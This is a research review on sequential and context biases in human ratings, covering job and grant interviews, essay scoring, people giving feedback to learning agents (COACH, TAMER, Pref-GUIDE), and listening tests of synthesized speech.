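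Job and scholarship interviews allow a much cleaner test. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analyzed about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 for jobs at a consulting company. The order of candidates was effectively random. Three evaluators, who had each seen different candidates beforehand, rated each candidate independently. The researchers could therefore use two of the ratings to measure the candidate's quality and study how the third was affected by the candidates that evaluator had seen earlier. They also reshuffled the interviews by computer to see what chance alone would produce.

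In interviews for a grant and for a job, interviewers rated a candidate lower when the previous candidate was better. This effect was about a quarter as large as that of an equal drop in the candidate's own quality in the grant interviews, and nearly half as large in the job interviews. After a vote to accept someone, the next candidate's chance of a yes fell by about 6 percentage points for the grant (from an average of 37%) and 13 points for the job (from 31%). Each extra yes given to a candidate's immediate predecessors also cut the candidate's chance of success in the final decision by about a fifth.

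In the grant interviews, the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate, and in the same direction. So an excellent answer doesn't necessarily give the next one the slight boost that Ren and colleagues' dot experiment suggested.

Speed dating also shows contrast, as Kramer notes in an article for The Conversation.

### Why some records show assimilation

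Zhao and colleagues studied 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, and the analysis accounted for each student's other English scores and each rater's general severity. Essays still scored higher when the same rater had just given high scores. The expected score was about 0.6 points higher out of 20 when four of the previous nine essays had received high scores than when only one had.

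Early laboratory experiments found contrast, meaning that mediocre essays scored lower after good essays and higher after poor ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the essays in the exam were hard to tell apart because they were all on one topic, and that skilled raters were confident in their judgments. They also think five days of intensive marking left raters too tired to make deliberate comparisons, so scoring became partly automatic. Attali's study of professional essay raters also found assimilation, in which an essay's score is pulled toward the score of the one before it. The effect weakened when more time passed between essays.

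Temporary changes in a rater's generosity could also explain the apparent assimilation in Zhao and colleagues' study, which measured context by the rater's own previous scores. If a rater is generous for an hour, all the scores from that hour go up together, which looks like assimilation even if no essay influenced another. Their model allows for raters who are always generous, but not for temporary generosity. They did find that neighboring errors looked independent, though a slow drift might be hard to detect that way. Other studies show that standards can drift. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* found that ratings of randomly ordered short stories rose over two weeks, while the medical examiners in Yeates and colleagues' study gave the same videos an average of 19.9 early in a session and 18.6 later. The interview study avoids the problem because other evaluators supplied the measure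 of the previous candidate's quality.

Laboratory experiments also tend to use extreme examples. A borderline performance after three good ones clearly invites comparison, but in an ordinary pile of essays, most differ only a little from the one before. This fits the theory that small differences produce assimilation and large ones produce contrast. It also fits the interviews, where large differences in quality accounted for the previous candidate's influence.

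Findings on other kinds of similarity are mixed. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (Kramer, Jones and Sharma, 2013) describes a study in which Damisch and colleagues found assimilation when people were told that two gymnasts came from the same country, and contrast when they were told that the gymnasts came from different ones. In the interviews, however, contrast was stronger when consecutive candidates shared characteristics such as gender and field of study. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest that a similar candidate comes to mind more easily and so becomes the standard for comparison. They also think assimilation is unlikely in interviews because evaluators are trying to tell candidates apart.

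The purpose of the judgment may therefore matter as much as the material. An evaluator looking for the best answers in a batch resembles the interviewers, and one sorting hundreds of similar answers into quality bands resembles the essay raters. But no experiment here varied only the purpose, and purpose can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues mention a similar analysis of the US medical licensing exam that found contrast even though those examiners were scoring, not selecting.

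### Caution early in a series

Judges also avoid extreme scores at the start of a series. Unkelbach and Memmert argue that they do this to leave room for higher or lower scores later. A professor who gives the first student an A has nothing higher to give if the second is much better. Starting with Bs and Cs avoids this problem, but it underrates an excellent first student and overrates a terrible one.

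Soccer referees in Germany's top league show far fewer yellow cards (warnings for serious fouls) in the first 15 minutes than later. To test whether this is only because games start gently, Unkelbach and Memmert showed referees videos of ten fouls, which experts had chosen so that about half would deserve a card. Referees who saw the fouls in the order of a game gave yellow cards for 36.4% of them, while those who judged each foul on its own, in random order, gave cards for 47.3%.

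Another experiment isolated the effect of expecting to rate more performances. Judges rated a single gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Some thought it was the only one they would rate, and others thought it was the first of eight. Of those expecting only one, 57% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those expecting eight. Theories based only on earlier items, such as range-frequency theory, can't explain the difference, because all the judges had seen the same performance.

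Unkelbach and his colleagues also showed people videos of real oral exams, with the same performances appearing either first or fifth. Good performances never received an A when shown first but received one 11.5% of the time when shown fifth. Poor performances received an F 22.4% of the time when shown first and 30.6% when shown fifth. The pattern appeared among both students and professors who gave such exams.

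Raters' reluctance to open with a high score complicates experiments in which the control group rates the target first. In *Relatively speaking*, the good trainee scored 0.65 points higher after a poor one than without a poor one beforehand. If the lower score came from clinicians who saw the good trainee first, this reluctance could explain some of the gap. When a team collects ratings of a model's answers, the first few scores in each session probably understate the difference between good and bad answers.

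Preliminary evidence from the oral exams suggests that this caution disappears if judges wait until the end of the series to give any scores. Waiting may not remove the contrast effect, though. The previous candidate still affected the grant evaluators' final ratings, which they gave after seeing everyone, although many had made provisional ratings along the way.

### Experience and careful thought

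In the grant interviews, a yes vote lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes vote by about 10 percentage points near the start of a sequence and by about 3 points near the end. This makes sense if evaluators compare each candidate with an average of those they remember, because each new candidate changes that average less than the one before. The effect was also about half as large when at least an hour separated two interviews, and close to zero when a night separated them.

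The effect was just as strong in evaluators who had attended several workshops in previous years as in newcomers, and interviewer training didn't reduce it. Among the essay raters, by contrast, those who had marked more exams showed less assimilation, as did those who agreed more with their colleagues. Individual raters varied greatly, and for seven of the 88, the data were consistent with no influence from earlier scores.

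In *Evaluating One Performance Among Others* (Chambers and Windschitl, 2009), 341 students listened to recordings of people taking a memory test, ending with a mediocre performance by "Tracy". One group heard three people who did better than Tracy, twice each, and four who did worse, once each. The other group heard four who did better, once each, and three who did worse, twice each. Tracy ranked fourth of eight in the first group and fifth in the second, yet the first group rated her lower. Hearing the better performances more often outweighed her higher rank, even though the repeats contained no new information.

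Just before the ratings, the researchers told half the students to think like scientists, to consider exactly how many people had beaten Tracy, and to expect their answers to be checked. This cut the gap between the groups from about 0.6 to 0.3 standard deviations. If the result carries over to AI evaluation, duplicate answers in a queue could shift ratings even when evaluators recognize them as duplicates.

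Such close attention is hard to sustain over hundreds of items, and a simple warning seems to be less effective. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of research on medical examiners, reports that examiners do not recognize how susceptible they are to contrast. In early 2023 the German grant program began using its pre-interview briefing to tell evaluators about the contrast effect and how to counteract it. Radbruch and Schiprowski found no significant change in how much one vote affected the next, and their data rule out a reduction of half or more.

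## Experiments on people who train or rate learning agents

Unlike a doctor who scores a video of a trainee, someone who trains an agent changes its behavior and may watch it improve for an hour. If the trainer's feedback gets harsher, earlier performances may have distorted their judgment, or they may be asking for more because the agent can now do more. Two research groups found much the same pattern, which one called a bias and the other called good teaching.

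### Ratings of Atari agents

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, ran six randomized trials with 900 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched recordings of agents playing an Atari video game (Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout). They rated each complete game from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"), usually without seeing the score. Beginner agents scored about 10% as much as a state-of-the-art agent, middling agents 40–60%, and expert agents about 100%.

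One group rated a beginner agent and then a middling one, and another rated an expert and then a middling one. A control group rated middling play twice, and its first rating served as the baseline. In all three games, people rated the middling agent above the baseline after seeing a beginner and below it after seeing an expert, and all of these differences were significant.

For one person picked at random from a context group and one from the control group, the table gives the chance that their ratings differ in the direction of contrast, counting a tie as half. This chance is calculated from the published test statistics and would be 50% if there were no effect.

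| Trial | Higher than baseline after a beginner | Lower than baseline after an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 66% | 66% |
| Beam Rider | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 69% | 64% |
| Pong, score visible | 73% | 55% |
| Pong, more skilled target | 63% | 64% |

Showing viewers the score gave them an objective standard but didn't remove the effect. The drop after watching an expert was no longer significant (p = 0.069), while the rise after watching a beginner was, if anything, larger.

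The other two trials used Pong agents from later in training than the main trial's target agent, which was 40% of the way through. The effect was still there at 60%, but at 80% neither difference from the baseline was significant (p = 0.054 after a beginner and 0.063 after an expert). Ramesh and colleagues suggest that viewers could hardly tell the 80% agent from the expert. This can't be the whole explanation, because the beginner must have been easy to tell from the 80% agent, and the beginner's effect wasn't significant either. The trial had fewer than 40 people in each group, so it may have been too small to detect an effect.

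One flaw in the design is that the baseline comes from the first game people rated, while the other target ratings come from the second. If people simply rate second games higher, that would exaggerate the rise after a beginner and hide part of the drop after an expert. The reluctance to open with an extreme score, which Unkelbach and Memmert found in other judges, could do the same in Breakout, where the middling agent's baseline was already 4.06. But an effect of position alone can't raise ratings in one group and lower them in the other, nor can it explain the gap between the two context groups, since both rated the target second. In the trial with visible scores, a person who had seen a beginner had a 78% chance of rating the target higher than a person who had seen an expert.

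Ramesh and colleagues also excluded many participants. The group sizes in their tests add up to 658, so about 27% of the recruits are missing, apparently because they failed questions about the task and the game. Since people answered these questions before watching anything, the clips can't have influenced who failed. The results therefore describe fairly attentive viewers. Each viewer rated only two games, so the results don't show how someone's standards might change over a long session.

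### One step by three dogs

In the virtual dog study, MacGlashan and colleagues told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at its task, and showed them examples of each kind of behavior. A bad dog cut straight across the forbidden squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest legal route. Each participant then trained a dog for three runs. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves, so the feedback did not change them. In the first two runs the dog behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the roundabout route. The researchers focused on the feedback participants gave for the first step of that third run, on a slider from −50 to 50.

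| Behavior in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The "bad" and "alright" groups differed by 28 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The only significant differences were between the "bad" group and each of the others. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

Everyone had seen all three kinds of behavior and knew the same best and worst cases, so the range of quality alone can't explain the result. People were responding to what this particular dog had been doing, or to what the researchers had told them about it.

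### Bias or teaching?

Ramesh and colleagues describe the shift in their ratings as a cognitive bias that distorts feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues, who consider the shift in theirs good teaching, model it with the *advantage function*:

$$A = Q - V$$

$Q$ is the value of taking a particular action and then behaving as usual, counting both immediate and later rewards. $V$ is the average value of the learner's current actions, weighted by how often it picks each one. So $A$ measures how much better the action is than the learner's usual behavior.

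Take three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. The table shows the feedback each would get from a trainer who follows the formula exactly.

| Learner's usual action | Feedback on the worst (0) | Feedback on the middle (5) | Feedback on the best (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best | −10 | −5 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues connect this pattern with three strategies that animal trainers use. A trainer can reward an imperfect action while it is still an improvement and punish it later, give stronger feedback for bigger changes, and stop rewarding a good habit once the learner has it.

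The model correctly predicts the sign of the feedback in the "bad" and "good" groups, but it fails in the "alright" group. That dog behaved the same as usual, so the model predicts feedback of about 0 for its step. Participants gave it −18.3 on average, which was significantly below zero and the lowest average of the three groups. They knew that a shorter legal route existed, and they had given feedback on this step twice before without the dog changing its behavior. They may have rewarded progress and punished a lack of it. Comparing the dog only with the ideal route wouldn't explain the data either, because participants would then have punished the "bad" group's dog too.

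A contrast effect also predicts kinder feedback after bad behavior than after good, so the dog experiment can't settle the dispute. The question people think they are answering matters more. A shift in ratings is an error if they think it is "How good was this game?", the natural reading of a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", because the answer shouldn't depend on the previous game. But if they think it is "Should the dog do more of this?", their answer should depend on what the dog already does.

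Some evidence suggests that people's role makes no large difference to which of these two questions they answer. In an experiment by Knox, Glass and colleagues, reported in *How humans teach agents*, students gave feedback to an agent playing Tetris. Some knew they were teaching it, and others believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned to play about equally well. The question remains open, though, because the experiment didn't test whether earlier play affected one group's feedback more than the other's.

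### Learning from feedback that moves

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), to learn from feedback of this kind. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another estimates whether each turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the second component with a person. After each action $a$ in situation $s$, it changes the numbers $\theta$ that determine the policy:

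$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $f$ is the person's feedback, $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the learner picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive feedback moves the policy along the gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)$, which makes the action more likely, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability keeps common actions from being favored just because they receive feedback more often.

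With the three actions above, a learner that usually picks the worst gets +5 when it tries the middle one and +10 when it tries the best, so both become more common. Once the learner usually picks the middle action, that action gets 0 and the best gets +5, so the learner keeps improving. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy settles at a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it.

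The proof also works if a trainer adds or subtracts any amount $v(s)$, as long as it is the same for every action in that situation. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so the added amounts cancel out on average:

$$\sum_a v(s)\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(s,a) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If a trainer who has just watched an expert takes three points off every score, COACH's updates stay the same on average, though individual updates may become noisier. This holds whether the deduction is a bias or a deliberate demand for better play. It doesn't hold for contrast effects that lower the scores of some actions more than others, as range-frequency theory predicts.

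A learner that treats feedback as a fixed property of each action can go badly wrong with the same numbers. Suppose the worst action is the most common early in training and the best action is the most common late. Each gets feedback of 0 while it is the most common, so averaging the stored scores makes the two actions look nearly the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that feedback relative to the learner's current competence is mathematically distinct from ordinary reward and better represented as an advantage.

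MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated a related failure on a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER, the algorithm that assumes feedback doesn't depend on current behavior, to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because the small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

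In the main robot tests, COACH learned all five behaviors, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the strategies that COACH is meant to exploit, so these tests show how well COACH works with a skilled trainer but not with ordinary users.

COACH assumes that trainers give one particular kind of feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that it can settle on a poor policy when trainers instead give the immediate reward for a step or mark it right or wrong, because the algorithm does not account for how much less later rewards should count than earlier ones. They proved that a corrected variant, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback. The proofs assume that a trainer gives one kind consistently, but results with the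 "alright" dog suggest that real trainers mix them.

A trainer can also misjudge the learner. To give exact advantage feedback, a person would have to know how often the agent picks each action, but people guess this from watching it. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied such guesses in *Can you see how I learn?* by showing videos of learning agents to nine interviewees and then to 34 survey respondents. One person thought an agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its reward concerned safety. The interviewees also readily credited agents with memories and deliberate strategies. Trainers may also find it difficult to see whether training has helped, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how users can evaluate this than to how agents learn from users.

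### How much damage could a stricter trainer do?

Ramesh and colleagues also simulated trainers who become stricter as an agent improves, and report that this cut performance by up to 98%. The figure is easy to misread as the cost of the contrast effect they had measured in people. No people took part in the simulation. Software multiplied the game's own reward by a number between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{trainer}} = L(C)\, R_{\text{game}}$$

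$C$ is the agent's highest score so far. The multiplier $L$ starts at 1 and falls linearly or exponentially as $C$ rises. In some runs $L$ changed with every new high score, in others every two million steps, and in others only once, halfway through the ten million training steps. The table gives the agents' average game scores over the last million steps.

| Simulated trainer | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
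|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes (baseline) | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Changes once, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Changes once, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every new high score, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Every new high score, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

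The 98% loss is in Breakout, where exponential damping sharply reduced the score at every frequency, even when the trainer changed only once. It also lowered the final score in the other three games. But a single linear change beat the baseline in all four games and doubled the score in Beam Rider. Linear changes every two million steps beat the baseline in two games.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that agents learn worse when the trainer changes more often or more steeply. Their results only partly support this. In Beam Rider, exponential damping did the least harm when it changed most often. When damping changed at every new high score, linear damping did worse than exponential in Pong and Space Invaders. The scores have no error margins, and the baseline often scored lower than a handicapped version of itself, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

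The damping is also an odd model of contrast. A disappointed viewer might give a middling game a 2 instead of a 3, and a disappointed dog trainer may scold instead of praising. But multiplying a reward by a number between 0 and 1 can't turn it into a punishment, despite what the paper's title suggests. If the multiplier stayed at one half, the best way to play would not change. (Pong is different because it also has penalties, which the simulated trainer made heavier as the agent improved.) The damage probably came from how the learning algorithm reacts to shrinking rewards. Common versions of this algorithm add a bonus for varied behavior, and once the game's reward is close to zero, that bonus could push a trained agent back toward random play.

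One lucky game also makes the simulated trainer stricter for the rest of training, whereas in Radbruch and Schiprowski's interviews the influence of the previous candidate had almost disappeared by the next day. So the simulation shows that a standard algorithm can lose what it has learned when feedback fades, but not how much human contrast effects would impair learning.

### When trainers go quiet

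In the early 2000s, users of an online chat room trained an agent by rewarding and punishing it. The average reward fell over time, even though the agent had learned what two of its most active trainers liked. A team tracking progress by average reward would have thought the agent was getting worse.

The advantage model predicts this decline, because a good action receives less positive feedback as it becomes habitual and eventually receives none. MacGlashan and colleagues consider the decline useful, since trainers can save their effort for behavior that still needs work. They also acknowledge that trainers may give less feedback simply because they get tired. In either case, the effect on learning depends on the algorithm. COACH does not change the policy when it gets no feedback, while an algorithm designed for steady reward may treat missing feedback as a sign of failure.

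A trainer's silence can also have opposite meanings. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) point out that a trainer may withhold reward to signal a mistake, or withhold punishment to signal that the learner is doing fine. They reviewed methods that learn which of these habits a trainer has, so that an agent can learn from silence as well.

Knox and colleagues tried to provoke more feedback by programming some Tetris agents to choose worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent. Across all trainers, this didn't significantly increase feedback, and the agents learned to play worse than agents that always chose the move they rated best. Among trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, feedback was somewhat more frequent, but that comparison involved only 26 people and was marginally significant (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues suggest that judgments of bad moves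 may not help an agent choose among the best ones, or that the misbehavior may have frustrated trainers into giving worse feedback. A team that mixed deliberately poor outputs into a queue to keep evaluators alert would face the same two risks.

### Corrections to a robot arm

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether a robot's success rate affects when people correct it. Each of 60 participants watched a robot arm put colored shapes into matching holes 64 times, and could push the arm toward the right hole at any time. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the other half. Participants believed the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its success, but it followed a script and everyone received full pay.

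| | Weak robot (25% success) | Strong robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11% | 3% |
| Successes that people "corrected" anyway | 2% | 10% |

People were stricter with the strong robot than with the weak one. They also corrected it earlier, except when its movements disguised where it was going. When the robots took the most direct path, people corrected the strong one with about 14% of the movement remaining, compared with 5% for the weak one.

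Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because people who trust a robot should let it carry on. Under the Bayesian account of assimilation, someone who combined each movement with the robot's record would also expect failure sooner from the weak robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the strong robot to a high standard and gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt.

Fatigue is an alternative explanation, since the weak robot needed three times as many corrections. However, people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, and fatigue would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Effort could still have mattered from the start, because pushing a robot arm dozens of times is hard work.

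Unlike a rating, a correction has a definite right answer in this task, because the shape either was or wasn't heading for the matching hole. A learning algorithm that treats silence as approval would count 11% of the weak robot's failures as successes, which puts mistakes in the training data even if people meant their leniency as encouragement.

### Comparing moments close together

The authors of *Pref-GUIDE* tried to make real-time feedback usable without deciding why it moves. They assumed that an evaluator's standard changes slowly. If each score $f$ is the quality $q$ of the behavior minus the evaluator's current standard $s$, the difference between two scores is

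$$f_1 - f_2 = (q_1 - q_2) - (s_1 - s_2)$$

When the two moments are close together, the standard has hardly changed, so the last term is nearly zero. The difference in scores then reflects the difference in behavior, even if the evaluator is much stricter than they were ten minutes earlier. Similarly, with advantage feedback, the middle action in the three-action example always scores 5 points less than the best, whichever action the learner usually picks.

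The method takes ten consecutive scores, which cover about five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. In each pair, the moment with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the whole range, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model learns from these pairs and takes over when the evaluator leaves.

The researchers tested the method on existing feedback from 50 evaluators, who had each spent five to ten minutes on each of three games. They compared it with a reward model trained to predict the raw scores. With feedback from the 15 evaluators who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained on pairs did significantly better than agents trained on raw scores in all three games. When the researchers drew pairs from the whole session instead of short windows, performance dropped, as expected if evaluators' standards drift. With feedback from all 50 evaluators,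 the method did slightly worse than raw scores in one game. Having the evaluators' separate reward models vote on each pair solved this, and in the two harder games the resulting agents beat agents trained on expert-designed rewards.

Short windows can't remove every context effect. If a spectacular move makes the next one look dull, both may fall within the same five seconds, and the contrast will still affect how they compare. Also, $V$ depends on the situation, so it cancels out of a comparison between two advantages only when both actions come from the same situation. Five seconds of play can include an easy moment and a hard one, and a trainer who rewards improvement may score a clumsy move at the hard moment above a good move at the easy one.

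## Listening tests that changed the range of quality

Unlike a learning agent, which changes while people train it, a recording of a computer voice stays the same. Researchers can play it to new listeners years later, among better or worse voices, and see whether its score changes. They usually report a *mean opinion score*, which is the average of a system's ratings from listeners who hear recordings one at a time and rate each from 1 to 5. Many papers have treated this average as an absolute measure of quality.

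### Removing the worse voices

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from an earlier test in which 304 people rated 187 systems. The systems covered more than a decade of text-to-speech and voice conversion (software that makes one speaker sound like another), though a few of the 187 were recordings of people rather than software. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked all 187 by score and ran four new tests, one each on the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. They reused the original recordings and recruited 200 new listeners, each of whom took part in only one test and heard about 180 recordings.

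The listening tests checked for range-equalizing bias, listeners' tendency to stretch the rating scale to fit the items they hear, which audio researchers compare to a rubber ruler. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and listeners give the worst voice they hear a 1, the best a 5, and the others ratings in proportion. In a test with the full range of voices, a voice with a quality of 70 gets a 3.8 and one with a quality of 80 gets a 4.2. If the researchers then remove every voice below 70, the same two voices get 1.0 and 2.3, while a perfect voice still gets a 5. Both scores have fallen, but the gap between them has more than tripled, so it is easier to detect.

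The real listeners did something similar, though less extreme.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall from original score | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with original order of the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
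| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. The lowest-rated of these systems, an entry in the 2011 Blizzard Challenge (a recurring competition for speech synthesizers), lost 1.28 points. Systems near the top of each test lost less, and a few gained. The largest gain was 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook narrator. Range-frequency theory predicts this uneven shift.

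Some decline was likely anyway, because Cooper and Yamagishi selected systems with high original scores, and some of those scores were high by luck. But each score was an average of 304 ratings, so if a system's ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, luck would typically move the average by only 0.06. The new listeners, all native English speakers, might also have been stricter than the original ones, but then they should have marked down the best systems too.

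The top 11 systems make 55 pairs. Only 2 of these differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the two narrowest tests. The larger number of ratings Cooper and Yamagishi collected doesn't fully explain this increase, since the 46-system test had fewer ratings per system than the original and still separated 17 pairs. But two features of the analysis may exaggerate the improvement. First, they used a statistical correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. If they corrected for every pair in each test, the threshold in the original test, where 187 systems made 17,391 pairs, was about 300 times stricter than in the last one. Second, just 24 people supplied all 384 ratings of each system in the last test, so those ratings weren't independent.

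The test of only the top 93 systems distinguished fewer pairs of those systems than the original test did (1,823 against 2,400), presumably because it had less than half as many ratings per system.

The order of the top 11 systems changed increasingly as the range narrowed. In the last test, its rank correlation with the original order was 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order, so this isn't evidence that a narrow range reverses people's preferences. Only systems that hadn't differed significantly swapped places, so much of the original order at the top was probably noise. A team that uses a test with a wide range of quality to pick the best of several good models may be choosing almost at random.

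Listeners in the narrowest test still gave high ratings more often than low ones, even though they never heard the poor systems. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that people keep some absolute sense of quality, which could come from voices they had heard elsewhere. But five of the 11 systems were human recordings, which weakens the evidence. With so many excellent voices in the set, ratings could lean high even if listeners compared the voices only with each other.

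### Adding better voices

Scores can also fall when researchers add better voices. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and had listeners rate them alongside four modern systems. The older systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the older systems stayed in the same order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. These results are consistent with a rubber ruler, where adding better voices pushes the scores of the others down and closer together.

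However, the two tests were about nine years apart, and listeners had probably become used to better voices in everyday life. That could have lowered the scores even without any modern systems in the test. The same researchers later extended the comparison with four experiments. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a news item from the research center where two of them worked, reports that the presence of worse or better systems affected the scores.

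Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that researchers across the field have been unintentionally narrowing the range of quality in their listening tests. Researchers tend to compare a new system with other recent ones, so the voices in a typical test keep getting better. Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system from Google, scored 4.53 in the 2018 paper that introduced it, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study.

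The three tests can't prove the effect by themselves, because they used different listeners, sentences, training data, settings and rating-scale steps. The later studies also paired Tacotron 2 with different vocoders, the components that produce the final sound. Readers often can't correct for such differences. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) surveyed papers from two speech conferences and found that most didn't report the scale's labels, its steps or the instructions to listeners. Across the surveyed papers, even human speech scored higher on average when listeners rated "quality" than when they rated "naturalness".

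*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers never to compare mean opinion scores across papers. To compare a new system with an older one, researchers should include both in the same listening test.

### Fixing the ends of the scale

If listeners stretch the scale to fit what they hear, researchers could make sure that everyone hears the same best and worst items, as the MUSHRA test (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) does. The International Telecommunication Union's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) sets out the procedure.

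In each trial, the listener switches freely between several versions (ideally no more than 12) of the same short recording and scores each from 0 to 100. One version is a hidden copy of the original, which the listener can also play openly for comparison. At least two others are deliberately degraded. The low-quality one has no sound above 3.5 kHz, so it is muffled like a phone call, and the mid-quality one has none above 7 kHz. Audio engineers call these degraded versions anchors, but the name is unrelated to anchoring bias. The remaining versions come from the systems under test. To screen out careless listeners, researchers discard the ratings of anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 in more than 15% of trials.

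Zieliński (2015) showed in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* that an item's score still depends on the other items in the test. He made versions of a jazz-rock excerpt by cutting off the high frequencies at different points, and had 120 people each rate one of two sets of 11. Both sets included the original, the two standard degraded versions and three other shared versions. The remaining five were fairly good in one set and fairly poor in the other.

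The mid-quality reference item scored up to 27.3 points higher among mostly poor versions than among mostly good ones. Other versions that appeared in both sets showed smaller gaps toward the ends of the scale. Range-equalizing bias can't explain this, since the best and worst versions were the same in both sets. Zieliński attributes it to *stimulus spacing bias*, a tendency to space ratings evenly along the scale even when the items are bunched together. Range-frequency theory predicts a similar gap of 25 points if rank counts for half of the rating, because the mid-quality item was better than seven of the ten other versions in the poor set but only two of the ten in the good set.

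Showing one slider at a time didn't reduce the effect, although Zieliński had suspected that the screen layout caused it, because listeners who see a row of sliders may want to spread them out. The words printed along the scale ("poor", "fair", "good") don't seem to be the main cause either. Balyka and Zielinski (2025), in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, tested more than 120 people with labeled and unlabeled scales and found that the mix of quality distorted scores more than the labels did.

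Experience may make listeners' scores shift a little less. Zieliński's listeners had never taken a listening test, while two earlier studies with experienced listeners found maximum shifts of 22% and 17% of the scale. The study that found 22% also changed the range itself, which shifted scores by up to 13%. In MUSHRA, the spacing of the items between the best and the worst may therefore matter more than the range.

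This limits what a team can do with reference items after a test. Matching the two groups' scores for the original and the low-quality version would have left most of the 27-point gap in the middle. The ITU standard warns against using additional reference items to rescale results between tests. Text-to-speech researchers also have no equivalent of the degraded versions, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that MUSHRA-like tests of text-to-speech are as relative as mean opinion scores.

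### Telling systems apart or comparing scores

In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) tried to keep the whole context fixed by having listeners rate one system at a time, always beside the same original and the same low-quality reference item. Adding a system to the benchmark then doesn't change what listeners hear alongside the others. This makes scores easier to compare across systems, but the scores still depend on which reference item the researchers choose.

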